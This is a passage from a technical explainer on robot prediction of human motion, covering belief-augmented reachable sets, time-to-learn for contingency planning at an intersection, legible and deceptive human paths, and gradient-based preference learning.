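From then on, the analysis treats all admissible headings equally. A heading just above the threshold extends the prediction as much as the most probable one, and headings below the threshold have no effect.

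δ is a probability density per radian rather than a probability, because headings are continuous. At δ = 0.2, a heading is kept if the 10-degree range centered on it has a probability of roughly 3.5% or more. A person who chose headings at random would have a density of 0.16 everywhere.

With a belief of 50% in each goal, walking straight ahead (density about 0.31) and walking directly to either goal (density 0.29) all stay in. With a belief of 95% in $g_1$, walking towards $g_2$ has a density of about 0.09 and drops out.

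The belief at which the analysis applies this test changes along the predicted path. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and the person takes two steps, each towards $g_1$, straight ahead or towards $g_2$. With discrete updates by Bayes' rule, the densities for the second step are:

| First step | Belief in $g_1$ afterwards | Second step towards $g_1$ | Second step straight ahead | Second step towards $g_2$ |
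|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards $g_1$ | 88% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Straight ahead | 50% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Towards $g_2$ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

At δ = 0.2, seven of the nine sequences remain. The analysis excludes the two in which the person starts toward one goal and then turns to the other.

A simpler predictor would compute the admissible set once, from the initial belief, and use it at every step, so all nine sequences would remain. Bajcsy points out that this would accidentally model a person who picks a new intent at random at every step. The fixed set can also be too small. At a belief of 50%, the admissible headings end 78 degrees to the left, but after a step towards $g_1$ they extend to 102 degrees. The fixed set would leave out the headings between these two angles, which have become likely enough to be admissible.

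The computation itself is the forward Hamilton-Jacobi equation from the first section, with the joint state in place of the position and the admissible set in place of all possible actions:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}+\max_{u_H\in\,\mathcal U(z)}\nabla_z V\cdot f(z,u_H)=0, \qquad V(z,0)=\ell(z).$$

Here $\ell$ is negative inside a small ball around the current joint state, for instance position (0, 0) and belief 0.5. The states with $V\le 0$ at a later time form the belief-augmented forward reachable set, which contains every combination of position and belief that the person's admissible actions can produce. In this example the set is three-dimensional, and $b$ tends to be high on the left of the room and low on the right.

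Planning requires only the positions, so the robot keeps every position that occurs in the set with any belief, and plans a path that avoids those positions at the corresponding times. Dropping the beliefs discards the information about what the robot will have learned by then. Bansal and colleagues keep planning separate from the belief to limit computation, so the robot benefits from learning only when it makes a new plan. Each plan still has to avoid wherever the person could be on the way to either goal, even though the prediction includes the moment when the robot could tell the two goals apart.

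### From the worst-case disc to a narrow prediction

The threshold δ determines how far the analysis trusts the model. These are the admissible headings in the example, measured from the person's midline:

| δ | Belief 50% in each goal | Belief 95% in $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | All |
| 0.02 | 146° left to 146° right | 158° left to 91° right |
| 0.1 | 107° left to 107° right | 125° left to 42° right |
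| 0.2 | 78° left to 78° right | 105° left to 18° right |
| 0.3 | 35° left to 35° right | 89° left to 1° right |

At δ = 0 every heading is admissible, so the predicted positions fill the whole worst-case disc. This set shrinks as δ rises and the belief begins to affect which headings are admissible. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with an initial belief of 80% in $g_1$. At a high δ, only headings that lead towards $g_1$ are admissible at first. These headings strengthen the belief in $g_1$, so the predicted positions and beliefs both shift towards $g_1$. At δ = 0.1, headings towards $g_2$ are admissible too, and the set spreads towards both goals.

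In the row for δ = 0.3, the threshold is too high. When both goals are equally likely, the admissible set excludes the headings straight toward each goal, because each has a density of only 0.29, but includes the headings between them. The robot would therefore not guard against the person walking straight to either goal, even though its model assumes the person is going to one of them. Above 0.31, no heading is admissible. Bansal and colleagues warn that an aggressive δ can make the set overly optimistic, but they give no rule for choosing one.

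A low δ has the opposite effect. Even if the robot is completely certain of $g_1$, walking towards $g_2$ has a density of 0.07, because the bell curves are so wide. With δ = 0.02, the robot therefore never excludes this heading while the goals are 90 degrees apart, however wrong its belief is. It can exclude the heading only once the person has walked far enough between the goals that the directions to them differ by more than about 115 degrees. This explains why Bansal and colleagues found that the initial belief made little difference to the set at low thresholds. The protection against a wrong belief comes mainly from the wide bell curves and the low threshold, so a robot with a more precise model of people would have less protection.

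### Does the set contain the person's real path?

Bansal and colleagues give a condition under which the prediction is safe to rely on. Let $\theta^*$ be the true hypothesis. Every action that is likely under $\theta^*$ must also be likely under the robot's belief at the start of the prediction:

$$p(u_H\mid x_H;\theta^*)\ge\delta \ \Longrightarrow\ p(u_H\mid z)\ge\delta \qquad\text{for all } u_H .$$

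The belief only has to separate likely actions from unlikely ones correctly, even if it is otherwise inaccurate. If it does, according to the paper, the set contains every position the person can reach through actions that are likely under $\theta^*$.

Suppose the person is going to $g_1$ and δ is 0.2. Headings up to 106 degrees to the left are likely under $g_1$ alone, but under a belief that gives both goals equal probability, the admissible headings end at 78 degrees, so the condition fails. In this example it fails for every belief short of certainty in $g_1$, because at the leftmost heading that is still likely under $g_1$, the density is exactly δ under $g_1$ and lower under $g_2$, so any mixture of the two falls below the threshold.

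How much this matters depends on δ. According to the model, a person walking to $g_1$ picks a heading in the missing range about 15% of the time at δ = 0.2, but only 0.7% of the time at δ = 0.02. A weaker guarantee does always hold. The mixture is never smaller than the belief in the true hypothesis multiplied by the density under that hypothesis, so every action with

$$p(u_H\mid x_H;\theta^*)\ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{b(\theta^*)}$$

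is admissible. With δ = 0.02 and a belief of only 10% in the true goal, this covers all headings within 61 degrees of that goal.

The condition also refers only to the belief at the start, while the analysis applies the threshold again at every later belief. A person can therefore act in ways that are likely under their real goal and still mislead the robot. Suppose people only use headings between the two goals. At even belief and δ = 0.2, all of these headings are admissible, so the condition holds for both goals. A person bound for $g_2$ then takes three steps 10 degrees to the left of the midline. Each step is likely under $g_2$, with a density of 0.24, but together they raise the belief in $g_1$ to 79%. Walking directly to $g_2$, the most probable action for this person, now has a density of 0.16 and is no longer admissible. The admissible headings end 30 degrees to the right, 15 degrees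 short of $g_2$.

A prediction made before the first step may still include the place where this person ends up. Taking the step towards $g_2$ first and the other three afterwards leads to the same point, and all four steps are admissible in that order. But this alternative route may not exist if the goals are close, because the directions to them then change with every step, or if furniture blocks the way. No alternative route exists for a prediction made after the three steps, so a person who then walks straight to $g_2$ leaves the predicted set immediately.

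The set is therefore guaranteed to contain the person's real path only if the condition holds at every belief that the person's likely actions can produce, and again at each new prediction. One remedy is to stop the belief in any hypothesis from falling too low. The term $k(b)$ does this for people who may change goals, because it keeps pulling the belief back towards $D_1$. Later safety filters apply a threshold to the belief in whole hypotheses instead of to the density of single actions.

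*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) also depends on correct inference. It uses recorded walks, sorted into modes such as crossing to the right, to predict where a pedestrian could go. The reachable set it computes provably contains the exact reachable set, but only if the classifier has identified the pedestrian's mode correctly and the recordings are labeled correctly.

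### A person who walks between the goals

Neither proof covers a person whose goal is missing from the list. To test that case, Bansal and colleagues placed the real goal, $g_3$, midway between $g_1$ and $g_2$, and had the person walk straight to it. They compared three predictors: the worst-case disc, the belief-augmented set and a Bayesian predictor that computes the full probabilities.

The Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the places where the person actually went, even though straight ahead is the most probable heading when the two goals are considered equally likely. This happens because errors in the same direction accumulate over many steps. In the model, a person going to $g_1$ misses the goal's direction a little at each step, independently of the other steps, so the misses largely cancel out. Someone who walks straight ahead misses $g_1$ by 45 degrees on the same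 side every time. After the 18 steps of a two-second prediction in Bajcsy's examples, that person would be about five standard deviations off the expected course to $g_1$, and just as far off the course to $g_2$. The predictor therefore assigns most of the probability to the left and right, and very little to the middle.

The belief-augmented set does not multiply probabilities along the path, so a long run of moderately likely steps is as admissible as a single one, and the set includes the region between the two goals.

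The researchers repeated the comparison with a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and one participant. A motion-capture system tracked the participant, and the robot measured its own motion with onboard sensors. The robot's goal lay behind the participant's starting position, so the two had to pass each other. The robot planned six seconds ahead and kept replanning as it drove.

| Predictor | What the robot did |
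|---|---|
| Worst-case disc | Swerved so far that it left the test area |
| Bayesian predictor | Collided with the participant |
| Belief-augmented set | Corrected its course early and reached its goal without a collision |

The first result follows from the size of the disc, which has a radius of 3.6 m after six seconds at 0.6 m/s. The other two show that the choice of predictor can determine whether a real robot hits someone. However, neither Bansal and colleagues nor Bajcsy reports how often they repeated the runs or how close the robot came to the participant.

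The test also suits the method unusually well, because straight ahead is at the same angle from both goals. Its density is therefore 0.31 whatever the robot believes, and a wrong inference can't remove it from the set of actions the robot considers. This changes only when the person gets close to the line between the goals. At δ = 0.2, walking straight ahead drops out of the set once each goal is more than 61 degrees off to the side. At δ = 0.02, it stays in the set all the way.

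### Simulated people who do not fit the model

Bajcsy tested the predictor more systematically in simulation, with δ = 0.02 and an initial belief of 50% in each goal. She measured accuracy and conservatism at every time step and averaged both over the walk. A prediction counted as accurate only if it contained the person's true position at every moment up to the horizon. Conservatism was the size of the predicted set as a percentage of the worst-case set, which by definition scores 100% on both measures.

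In the first series, the person walked to $g_1$, and Bajcsy varied the random deviation in the heading across five levels, from none to a standard deviation of 180 degrees, with seven random starting positions per level. Both predictors always assumed a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The belief-augmented set remained highly accurate at all five levels. It took up about 45% of the worst-case set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian prediction.

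This set is smaller than the threshold alone would produce. For distant goals and δ = 0.02, the admissible headings would fill about three quarters of the disc even if the robot were certain of one goal. Nearby goals would make the set smaller, because a person who walks away from a nearby goal soon has it behind them, and the model then assigns a low probability to further steps in the same direction. The 55% reduction may therefore depend on the size of the room and the position of the goals.

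In the second series, the person walked in a straight line to one of seven goals unknown to the robot, some close to a known goal and some far from one. In the third, the person walked to $g_2$ but had to go around one of seven obstacles missing from the robot's model. The Bayesian predictor became less accurate as the goals moved further from the known ones and the detours grew longer. The belief-augmented set remained more accurate in both series, though Bajcsy claims only "relatively higher" accuracy and shows the values in plots.

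One of the detours shows why it matters to include the belief in the prediction. The person first heads towards $g_1$ to get around the obstacle, and the robot's belief in $g_1$ rises sharply. The Bayesian predictor then places most of its probability on the way to $g_1$, so its prediction is wrong when the person turns back to $g_2$. The belief-augmented set starts from the same misleading belief, but it still allows a slightly suboptimal step away from $g_1$. In the prediction, that step lowers the belief in $g_1$, which makes further steps towards $g_2$ more likely. As a result, the predicted set contained the person's whole path.

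These results suggest that the method tolerates moderate errors in the list of goals and in the assumed precision. They come from a small number of simulated walks, and neither the simulated people nor the people in the model responded to the robot. Bajcsy's proposed future work includes studying how comfortable real people feel near such a robot, scaling the method to several people, and combining it with an estimate of model confidence.

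### Fixed goals, changing goals and the cost of each

Bajcsy also compared the predictors for a person with a fixed goal and for one who may switch. The difference is large for the Bayesian predictor. If the robot is confident that the person is going to $g_1$ and the goal is modeled as fixed, the predictor gives a very low probability to a walk directly to $g_2$. If the person may switch, places near $g_2$ become somewhat likely. The belief-augmented set spreads towards $g_2$ in both cases, because it includes gradual drift away from $g_1$ even when the goal is modeled as fixed. It therefore depends less on whether the designer is right about the person keeping the same goal.

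For a fixed goal, the belief-augmented set contained the Bayesian prediction in every case shown. To make the two comparable, Bajcsy kept the Bayesian predictor's most likely states up to a total probability of $1-\delta$. This choice is a convention, because the belief-augmented set's threshold applies to single actions and the Bayesian predictor's applies to positions.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. Bajcsy's Bayesian predictor sums over every sequence of goals that a changeable person might have, and with two goals the number of sequences doubles at each time step. She found horizons beyond 1.8 seconds, or 11 steps, computationally prohibitive. The computation for the belief-augmented set grows only in proportion to the horizon. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Bayesian method, because the next goal in this model depends only on the present one.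 A predictor could therefore carry forward one map of positions for each current goal and merge the sequences at every step, and its computation would also grow in proportion to the horizon.

The belief-augmented set becomes hard to compute when the list of goals is long, because each additional goal adds a dimension to the state. With four possible goals, one person already takes up all five dimensions that a grid can handle, leaving none for the robot.

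## A left turn at an intersection

In the two-goal room, every plan had to avoid the paths to both goals because the planner did not account for what the robot was about to learn. If the planner could compute in advance how long the robot would need to recognise the person's goal, the robot could avoid both paths until then and only one afterwards. Chapter 7 of Bajcsy's dissertation presents a method for computing this time, which she developed with Anand Siththaranjan, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan.

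The main example is a self-driving car turning left at a four-way intersection without traffic lights. A human driver approaches in the opposite lane and will either go straight on, across the robot car's path, or turn left. In the model, the human-driven car moves at a fixed 6 m/s, and every 0.0891 s the driver chooses to go straight or to turn left or right at 3.5 radians per second. A real car turning this hard at 6 m/s would need about 2.1 g of sideways grip, roughly twice what ordinary tyres provide, so the modelled driver can change course more abruptly than a real one. The driver follows the noisily rational model and, like the walkers in the earlier examples, does not react to the robot.

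### A learning system that the driver steers

The joint state consists of the human-driven car's position and heading and the robot's belief $b$ that the driver is going straight on:

$$z = (h_x,\ h_y,\ \phi_H,\ b).$$

The learning dynamics apply Bayes' rule once per observation. Because time now advances in steps, the belief can jump, and the smooth approximation that Bansal and colleagues used is unnecessary. The framework also works with other learning rules, such as adjusting a preference by gradient steps.

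Control engineers call the input that moves a system its control. Here the control is the driver's steering action $u_H$, which moves the car and changes the robot's belief. The robot only observes, and Bajcsy warns readers not to take the formulation to mean that it can control what the person does. The calculation finds which sequences of human actions would lead the robot's belief to a given value, and how soon.

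The analysis needs a target, which in this case is a set of beliefs and not a place. To find out how long the robot takes to recognise a driver who is going straight on, Bajcsy uses

$$\mathcal L = \{z : b \ge 0.9\},$$

with the car anywhere on the road. For a driver who turns left, the condition is $1-b\ge 0.9$. For $\ell(z)$, which again is positive only outside the set, $0.9-b$ would serve. The value function is the closest that the joint state comes to the target within the horizon $T$:

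$$V(z) = \min_{u_H(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\in\{0,\Delta t,\dots,T\}} \ell\big(\xi_t(z,u_H)\big),$$

where $\xi_t(z,u_H)$ is the joint state after time $t$ if the driver follows the action sequence $u_H$. Dynamic programming computes it backwards from the end of the horizon:

$$V^t(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \min_{u_H\in\,\mathcal U} V^{t+\Delta t}\big(f(z,u_H)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V^T(z)=\ell(z).$$

Here a value of zero or less means that the robot learns the driver's intent in time, whereas in the collision problems it meant danger.

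As written, the driver minimises the value and so helps the robot to learn as fast as possible, which gives the best case. For the worst case, a maximum replaces the minimum over $u_H$, and the driver withholds evidence for as long as the admissible action set $\mathcal U$ allows. In both cases the time-to-learn from a starting state $z^0$ is

$$\mathrm{TTL} = \min\{t : V^{T-t}(z^0)\le 0\}.$$

$V^{T-t}$ is the value with $t$ seconds of the horizon left, so the formula gives the shortest time in which the belief reaches the target, either with the driver's help or despite the driver's efforts to prevent it. One stored value function is enough to compute this time for every starting position and prior.

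The worst-case time-to-learn keeps the outer minimum, so the robot counts as having learned the intent as soon as its belief reaches 90%, even if a later action lowers that belief again.

### Six observations or forty-six

The robot's log-odds must rise by $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ to take its belief in the driver's true intent from 50% to 90%. Suppose every observation has a likelihood ratio (true intent over the other one) of at least $r$, whatever the driver does. The robot then needs at most $\ln 9/\ln r$ observations, rounded up. If its belief in the true intent starts at 10%, the required increase doubles.

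| Likelihood ratio of the least informative action | Observations from 50% to 90% | Time | Observations from 10% to 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.53 s | 11 | 0.98 s |
| 1.12 | 20 | 1.78 s | 39 | 3.47 s |
| 1.05 | 46 | 4.10 s | 91 | 8.11 s |
| 1 or less | No limit | Infinite | No limit | Infinite |

The intersection study uses a horizon of 1.782 s, or exactly 20 observations. With an even prior, the calculation can therefore give a finite worst-case time only if the driver's least informative course has an average ratio of at least about 1.12.

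The last row covers a driver who may take any action. The probabilities of the three steering actions add up to 100% under either intent, so at every moment at least one action is no more likely under the true intent than under the other (a ratio of 1 or less). A driver who always chooses such an action never raises the robot's belief in the true intent. Bajcsy describes the worst-case time without restrictions as very conservative, but for this kind of model it is infinite.

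A finite answer therefore depends on removing actions from the set. The intersection study keeps only the actions that are likely enough under the intent being analysed, $g^*$:

$$\mathcal U = \{u_H : P(u_H\mid x_H;g^*)\ge 0.27\}.$$

The restriction exists because even an unhelpful driver must eventually complete the manoeuvre. With three actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least a third, so a threshold of 0.27 always leaves the driver at least one action.

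The result can be very sensitive to this number. Take a driver who is going straight on and, for simplicity, suppose the probabilities stay the same as the car moves:

| Steering action | Probability if the driver is going straight on | Probability if the driver is turning left | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 28% | 60% | 0.47 |
| Straight on | 50% | 28% | 1.79 |
| Right | 22% | 12% | 1.83 |

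At a threshold of 0.27, steering left is admissible. The driver can keep steering left and move the robot's belief in the wrong direction, so the worst-case time to reach 90% confidence in the driver's true intent is infinite. At a threshold of 0.30, only "straight on" is admissible, and the robot reaches 90% after four observations, or 0.36 s. On a real road, the probabilities change as the car turns, because a driver who has veered left must steer back to go straight on. This limits how long the deception can last, but the threshold still determines which deceptions the analysis considers.

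Bajcsy does not derive the threshold of 0.27. The actions it excludes are not rare, because with three options, two excluded actions can have a combined probability of up to 54% under the model. In the example with a threshold of 0.30, a driver who behaves exactly as the model describes steers straight four times in a row only about 6% of the time. The "worst case" therefore covers only drivers who always choose one of their more probable actions. This assumption fits a driver who holds a steady course much better than one as erratic as the noisily rational model implies.

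### The slower hypothesis sets the time

The robot does not know which intent is the true one, so it needs a time by which it will recognise either. Bajcsy computes the worst-case time for each and takes the longer:

$$t_b = \max\{\mathrm{TTL}_{g_1},\ \mathrm{TTL}_{g_2}\}.$$

Suppose the robot needs at most 0.5 s to recognise that a driver is going straight and at most 1.2 s to recognise that a driver is turning left. If it stops guarding against both possibilities after 0.5 s, it may not yet have recognised a left turn. By 1.2 s, it will have recognised the driver's intent in either case.

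The earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues takes the minimum of the two worst-case times instead, and states that the robot can stop guarding against both possibilities after that time. This is probably a mistake, since the argument works only with the maximum.

That paper contains a first calculation of this kind. A pedestrian either walks straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or picks headings at random. The robot starts with a probability of only 10% that the pedestrian is walking straight, although this is true, and has to reach 90%. Bansal and colleagues found that this takes 3.2 s in the best case, when the pedestrian walks exactly straight ahead, and 11.2 s in the worst, when the pedestrian walks at an angle of 15 degrees. They describe this angle as the least likely heading above their threshold of 0.3.

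A hand calculation with Bayes' rule gives similar results. A heading of exactly straight ahead multiplies the odds that the pedestrian is walking straight by 25, so two observations are enough. By the stated figures, the last admissible heading is 13 degrees, which multiplies the odds by 1.9, so the robot needs seven observations. The two reported times have the same ratio of 2 to 7 and would fit one observation every 1.6 s, though the paper does not give its observation rate. The reported 15 degrees may come from the spacing of the headings in the computation. At exactly 15 degrees, the density is 0.13, below the 0.16 for random headings, so each observation would lower the odds that the pedestrian is walking straight.

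The paper gives times only for the pedestrian who walks straight. For the one who moves at random, the same threshold excludes every heading, because each has a density of 0.16. A threshold below 0.16 admits every heading, including straight ahead, and the robot will never infer random motion from someone who happens to walk straight. The maximum time over both hypotheses is therefore undefined or infinite in this example. A robot can use a worst-case time to decide when to stop guarding only if each hypothesis, once restricted to its likely actions, can be distinguished from the others.

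### One plan with two endings

The robot car uses the computed time in contingency planning, which Hardy and Campbell had applied to autonomous cars in 2013. A contingency plan starts with one shared segment and then splits into a separate branch for each intent. The moment of the split is the branching time $t_b$. The planner chooses all segments together by minimising

$$J_{\text{share}}\big(x_R^{0:t_b}\big)+\sum_{g} b(g)\,J_{\text{cont}}\big(x_R^{t_b+1:N},g\big),$$

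where $x_R$ is the robot's planned path and $N$ is the end of the plan. Both costs penalise hitting fixed obstacles, missing the robot's goal and changing acceleration sharply. The shared cost also penalises collisions with the human-driven car on either of its possible courses, while each branch considers only the course that belongs to its own intent.

If the plan branches too early, the robot must choose a branch while both intents are still likely, and it may already be where no path is safe under both. If the plan branches too late, the robot loses time it could have used to drive on. Setting $t_b$ to the longest worst-case time-to-learn is meant to make the plan branch as early as is safe.

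Bajcsy compared three planners in simulation. One guarded against both intents for the whole horizon, one branched after a fixed 0.3265 s, and one branched at the computed time. She varied the starting speeds of both cars, the driver's true goal and the robot's prior. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Planner | Robot's prior | Remaining distance to the robot's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
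|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both intents | Not applicable | 6.88 m (1.14) | 0.73 m (0.95) |
| Branches after 0.3265 s | Correct | 5.13 m (1.89) | 0.19 m (0.21) |
| Branches after 0.3265 s | Incorrect | 5.13 m (1.89) | −1.55 m (0.99) |
| Branches after 0.3265 s | Uniform | 6.10 m (0.79) | −0.76 m (1.19) |
| Branches at the computed time | Correct | 2.33 m (2.29) | 0.58 m (0.77) |
| Branches at the computed time | Incorrect | 5.25 m (2.88) | 0.54 m (0.88) |
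| Branches at the computed time | Uniform | 3.42 m (3.13) | 0.55 m (0.77) |

The planners are most usefully compared under a uniform prior, when the robot has no idea what the driver will do. In that case, branching at the computed time left the car half as far from its goal as guarding against both intents did, and reduced the average gap by only 18 cm. A wrong prior eliminated most of the efficiency gain but hardly changed the gap.

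The fixed time of 0.3265 s covers only three full observation intervals. To get from 50% to 90% in three observations, each would need a likelihood ratio of at least 2.1. Bajcsy presents this planner to show what an uninformed choice can do, so it is not a strong competitor. A fixed time of 1.5 s might have been just as safe as the computed time at this intersection, but the computation avoids having to find such a number by trial and error for each new starting position and prior.

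The table provides only limited evidence. For the two planners that look safe, the standard deviation of the gap is larger than the average, so some of their runs may also have ended in contact. Bajcsy does not report the number of collisions or the number of runs. The planner weighs the penalty for a collision against other penalties, so even a correct branching time would not guarantee that the cars stay apart. Each branch also avoids only one predicted course per intent, whereas a reachable set would cover all the likely ways the driver could carry out that intent. Bajcsy does not state the computed branching times, although the horizon limits them to 1.782 s.

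If a car's beliefs are well calibrated and it commits to one branch at exactly 90% belief, it will choose the wrong one a tenth of the time. Raising the target to 99% would take 12 observations instead of six at a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which adds about half a second.

### Branching times in later planners

The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still calls choosing the branching time a central challenge, because an early split makes the car less cautious but is dangerous if the important uncertainty has not been resolved by then. If the split comes after the end of the plan, the car must follow a single sequence of controls that works for every intent.

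*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) uses a jaywalking example to show both extremes of when a plan can split. A car approaches a pedestrian who wants to reach either the left or the right side of the road, and the car treats both as equally likely. If the plan splits at the first step, the car gets an efficient plan for each side but has to pick one immediately, and has a 50% chance of being on a collision course. If the plan never splits, the car brakes hard because both sides of the road seem blocked. If the plan splits somewhere in between, the car can move forward slowly in a way that suits either outcome.

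Peters and colleagues' planner models the pedestrian as someone who reacts to the car, which the time-to-learn analysis does not. To keep the planning problem solvable, they simplify the learning by assuming that, within each plan, the robot's belief stays fixed until the branching time and then jumps to certainty. They estimate the branching time while the car is driving, whereas the reachability calculation derives it from the learning rule.

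*RACP* (2024), which adds a measure of risk to contingency planning, objects to computing the branching time by offline reachability analysis for two reasons. The computation needs a grid over the state space, and it assumes the worst behaviour of others, so it returns the latest moment at which the car could become certain. The grid is manageable at the intersection, where the joint state has four dimensions, but would not be with several drivers or many intents. The worst-case assumption matters less if the car keeps replanning, because when the driver makes their intent clear early, the next plan starts from a belief that is already close to certain and gives little weight to the branch for the other intent.

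According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, some planners branch at the last moment when the car can still decide safely, and others let the optimiser choose the branching time along with the path. A contingency plan is sound if the worst-case time-to-learn is shorter than the time left until the last safe moment, so that the robot knows the intent before it has to decide. If the worst-case time-to-learn is 1.2 s and the last safe moment is at 0.9 s, the car has to slow down to gain time, however likely one of the intents seems.

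With more than one other road user, a single branching time makes the robot wait until the last person's intent becomes clear. A nearby cyclist may reveal their intent long before a pedestrian further away. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) allow the plan to split several times, once for each agent whose intent the robot expects to learn. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance problems with three agents, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. In the problems that both planners solved, the objective they minimize was 15% lower for the driven path. A planning step took 0.46 s on average instead of 1.72 s, because the new solver handles the possible combinations of intents in parallel. The branching times are still estimates that the planner holds fixed while computing each plan, so every split still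 needs a way to calculate its branching time.

### How soon a robot can notice that its model is wrong

The quadcopter could lower its model confidence β only after the person did something unexpected. Time-to-learn is a lower bound on this delay. In Bajcsy's example, a robot in a bookstore models a person as walking to the door. The robot has two hypotheses, that the model describes the person (β = 1) and that the person picks actions at random (β = 0). The target set contains every belief that gives β = 0 a probability of at least 90%.

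This time the person minimises the value and may take any action. The result is the shortest time in which the person's actions could lead the robot to infer that its model is wrong. The person walks at 0.6 m/s or stands still, and the robot makes one observation every 0.4545 s.

With an even prior, Bajcsy computed the time for 1,010 starting positions. It ranged from 0.9 s to 2.72 s, or two to six observations. A person who starts in the open space near the door can walk directly away from it, which quickly shows the robot that the door is not the goal. Someone who starts in the lower right-hand corner of the map can move only left or up. Both directions could be part of a route to the door, so the robot learns little from either.

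The four-direction walker from the first section shows where such differences come from. A step away from the goal is about 3.3 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 1, so two such steps raise the robot's belief in β = 0 from 50% to 90%. A sideways step is only 1.4 times as likely, so the robot needs seven of them to reach the same belief.

A robot that starts out confident in its model takes longer to lose that confidence. Bajcsy confirmed this for 121 starting positions and eight priors. In the walker example, a robot with an initial belief of only 10% in β = 0 needs to observe four steps away or 13 sideways steps, which would take 1.8 s or 5.9 s at the bookstore's observation rate.

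Bajcsy concludes that a robot must replan faster than the best-case time to react quickly enough to unmodelled behaviour, and that it should be more careful around people in cramped parts of a room, where it learns more slowly. If the evidence takes 2.72 s to arrive, however, replanning every half second only keeps the planner from adding further delay and does not help the robot notice the problem sooner. A person walking at 0.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in 2.72 s, and the robot's safety margin has to allow for that distance because its predictions may be wrong throughout that time.

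These figures are also best cases, because they assume that the person's actions contradict the model as clearly as the room allows. If someone walks part of the way to the door and then turns towards a bookshelf, the robot first becomes more confident in its model and has to unlearn that confidence before it can reach the target. The worst-case time has no limit, because a person who walks to the shelf next to the door may never give the robot any sign that its model is wrong.

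The times also depend heavily on the observation interval. Observing the person twice as often would at most halve them, and in practice would save less, because headings measured close together are not independent evidence. The numbers of observations therefore transfer to another robot more easily than the times in seconds.

### Legible and deceptive paths

Besides a time, the value function provides the actions that lead to it. At each joint state, the fastest way to inform the robot is

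$$u_H^t(z) = \arg\min_{u_H\in\,\mathcal U} V^{t+\Delta t}\big(f(z,u_H)\big),$$

and a maximum over the worst-case value function gives the slowest. Roboticists call motion legible if an observer can quickly infer its goal, and deceptive if it hides the goal or suggests another one.

Bajcsy computed both kinds of path for a person in a living room with two possible goals. The person could take only actions with a probability above 0.15 under their true goal, and the robot had to reach a belief of 90%. She compared these paths with the most direct path to each goal:

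| | Direct path | Legible path | Deceptive path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 1.03 s | 1.03 s | 5.13 s |
| The other goal | 2.05 s | 1.03 s | 3.08 s |

The direct path to one goal tells the robot where the person is going as quickly as any other path would, but for the other goal the person can halve the time the robot needs by exaggerating their motion. The legible path to $g_1$, for example, begins with a quick move to the left, although the efficient route leads straight ahead. Earlier work on legible motion rewarded agents for being clear along the whole path. Minimising the time-to-learn rewards clarity only until the observer is sure, which suits a robot that is waiting to choose between two plans.

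On the deceptive paths the person zigzags, so each new piece of evidence partly cancels the one before. The threshold excludes any step that would be implausible for someone with that goal, but the robot still needs up to five times as long to infer the goal as on the direct path. The person covers about 3 m in 5.13 s, and a contingency plan that uses this as its branching time has to guard against both goals until then. Someone weaving between chairs, with no hostile intent, may produce much the same observations. The robot in this analysis can only wait until the evidence is clear, whereas Hu and colleagues later let the robot choose actions to counter such deception.

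## Learning preferences by gradient steps

Most of the robots described so far keep probabilities for a short list of hypotheses. A preference, such as how far someone stays from the furniture, can take any value in a range, so many robots store a single estimate of it and adjust it slightly after each observation. The joint state then contains this estimate instead of the belief, and the reachability computation works as before. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) similarly treats gradient descent on one estimate, Kalman filters and particle filters as versions of the same belief updater.

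Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, the paper behind the time-to-learn analysis, applied the idea to a person in the bookstore from the previous section. The person weighs reaching a goal against keeping away from obstacles:

$$r(x_H,u_H;w) = (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{goal}}(x_H,u_H) + w\,\mu_{\text{obs}}(x_H,u_H).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{goal}}$ increases closer to the goal and $\mu_{\text{obs}}$ increases farther from obstacles. A person with $w=0$ cares only about the goal, and a person with $w=1$ cares only about staying far from obstacles.

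### From a likelihood to an update

The robot uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. This is also called the maximum-entropy model, because it is the most spread-out distribution of actions that has a given average score. The logarithm of an observed action's probability is

$$\ln P(u_H\mid x_H;w) = Q(x_H,u_H;w) - \ln\sum_{u'} e^{Q(x_H,u';w)} .$$

To make the observed action more probable, the robot moves $w$ in the direction in which this expression rises. Write $D(u)$ for the derivative of $Q(x_H,u;w)$ with respect to $w$. The derivative of the second term is the average of $D$ under the model's own probabilities, so the learning dynamics are

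$$w^{+} = w + \alpha\Big(D(u_H) - \sum_{u'} P(u'\mid x_H;w)\,D(u')\Big).$$

$D(u_H)$ measures how much more the observed action favours clearance than progress. The sum is the value that the robot expected at its present estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves for a given surprise. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the bracket as the gradient of $Q$ minus its expected value. This matches the likelihood only if the probabilities in the expectation stay fixed during differentiation.)

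Suppose the goal is a chair at a table, and the table is the obstacle. A step ahead brings the person 1 m closer to the chair but costs 1 m of clearance, a step back does the opposite, and a sideways step changes neither. If $Q$ counts only the next step, $D$ is the clearance gained minus the progress made. The robot starts at $w = 0.9$ with α = 0.1:

| Observed step | $D$ | Probability at $w=0.9$ | New estimate |
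|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | −2 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Sideways | 0 | 27% | 0.80 |
| Back | +2 | 61% | 1.00 |

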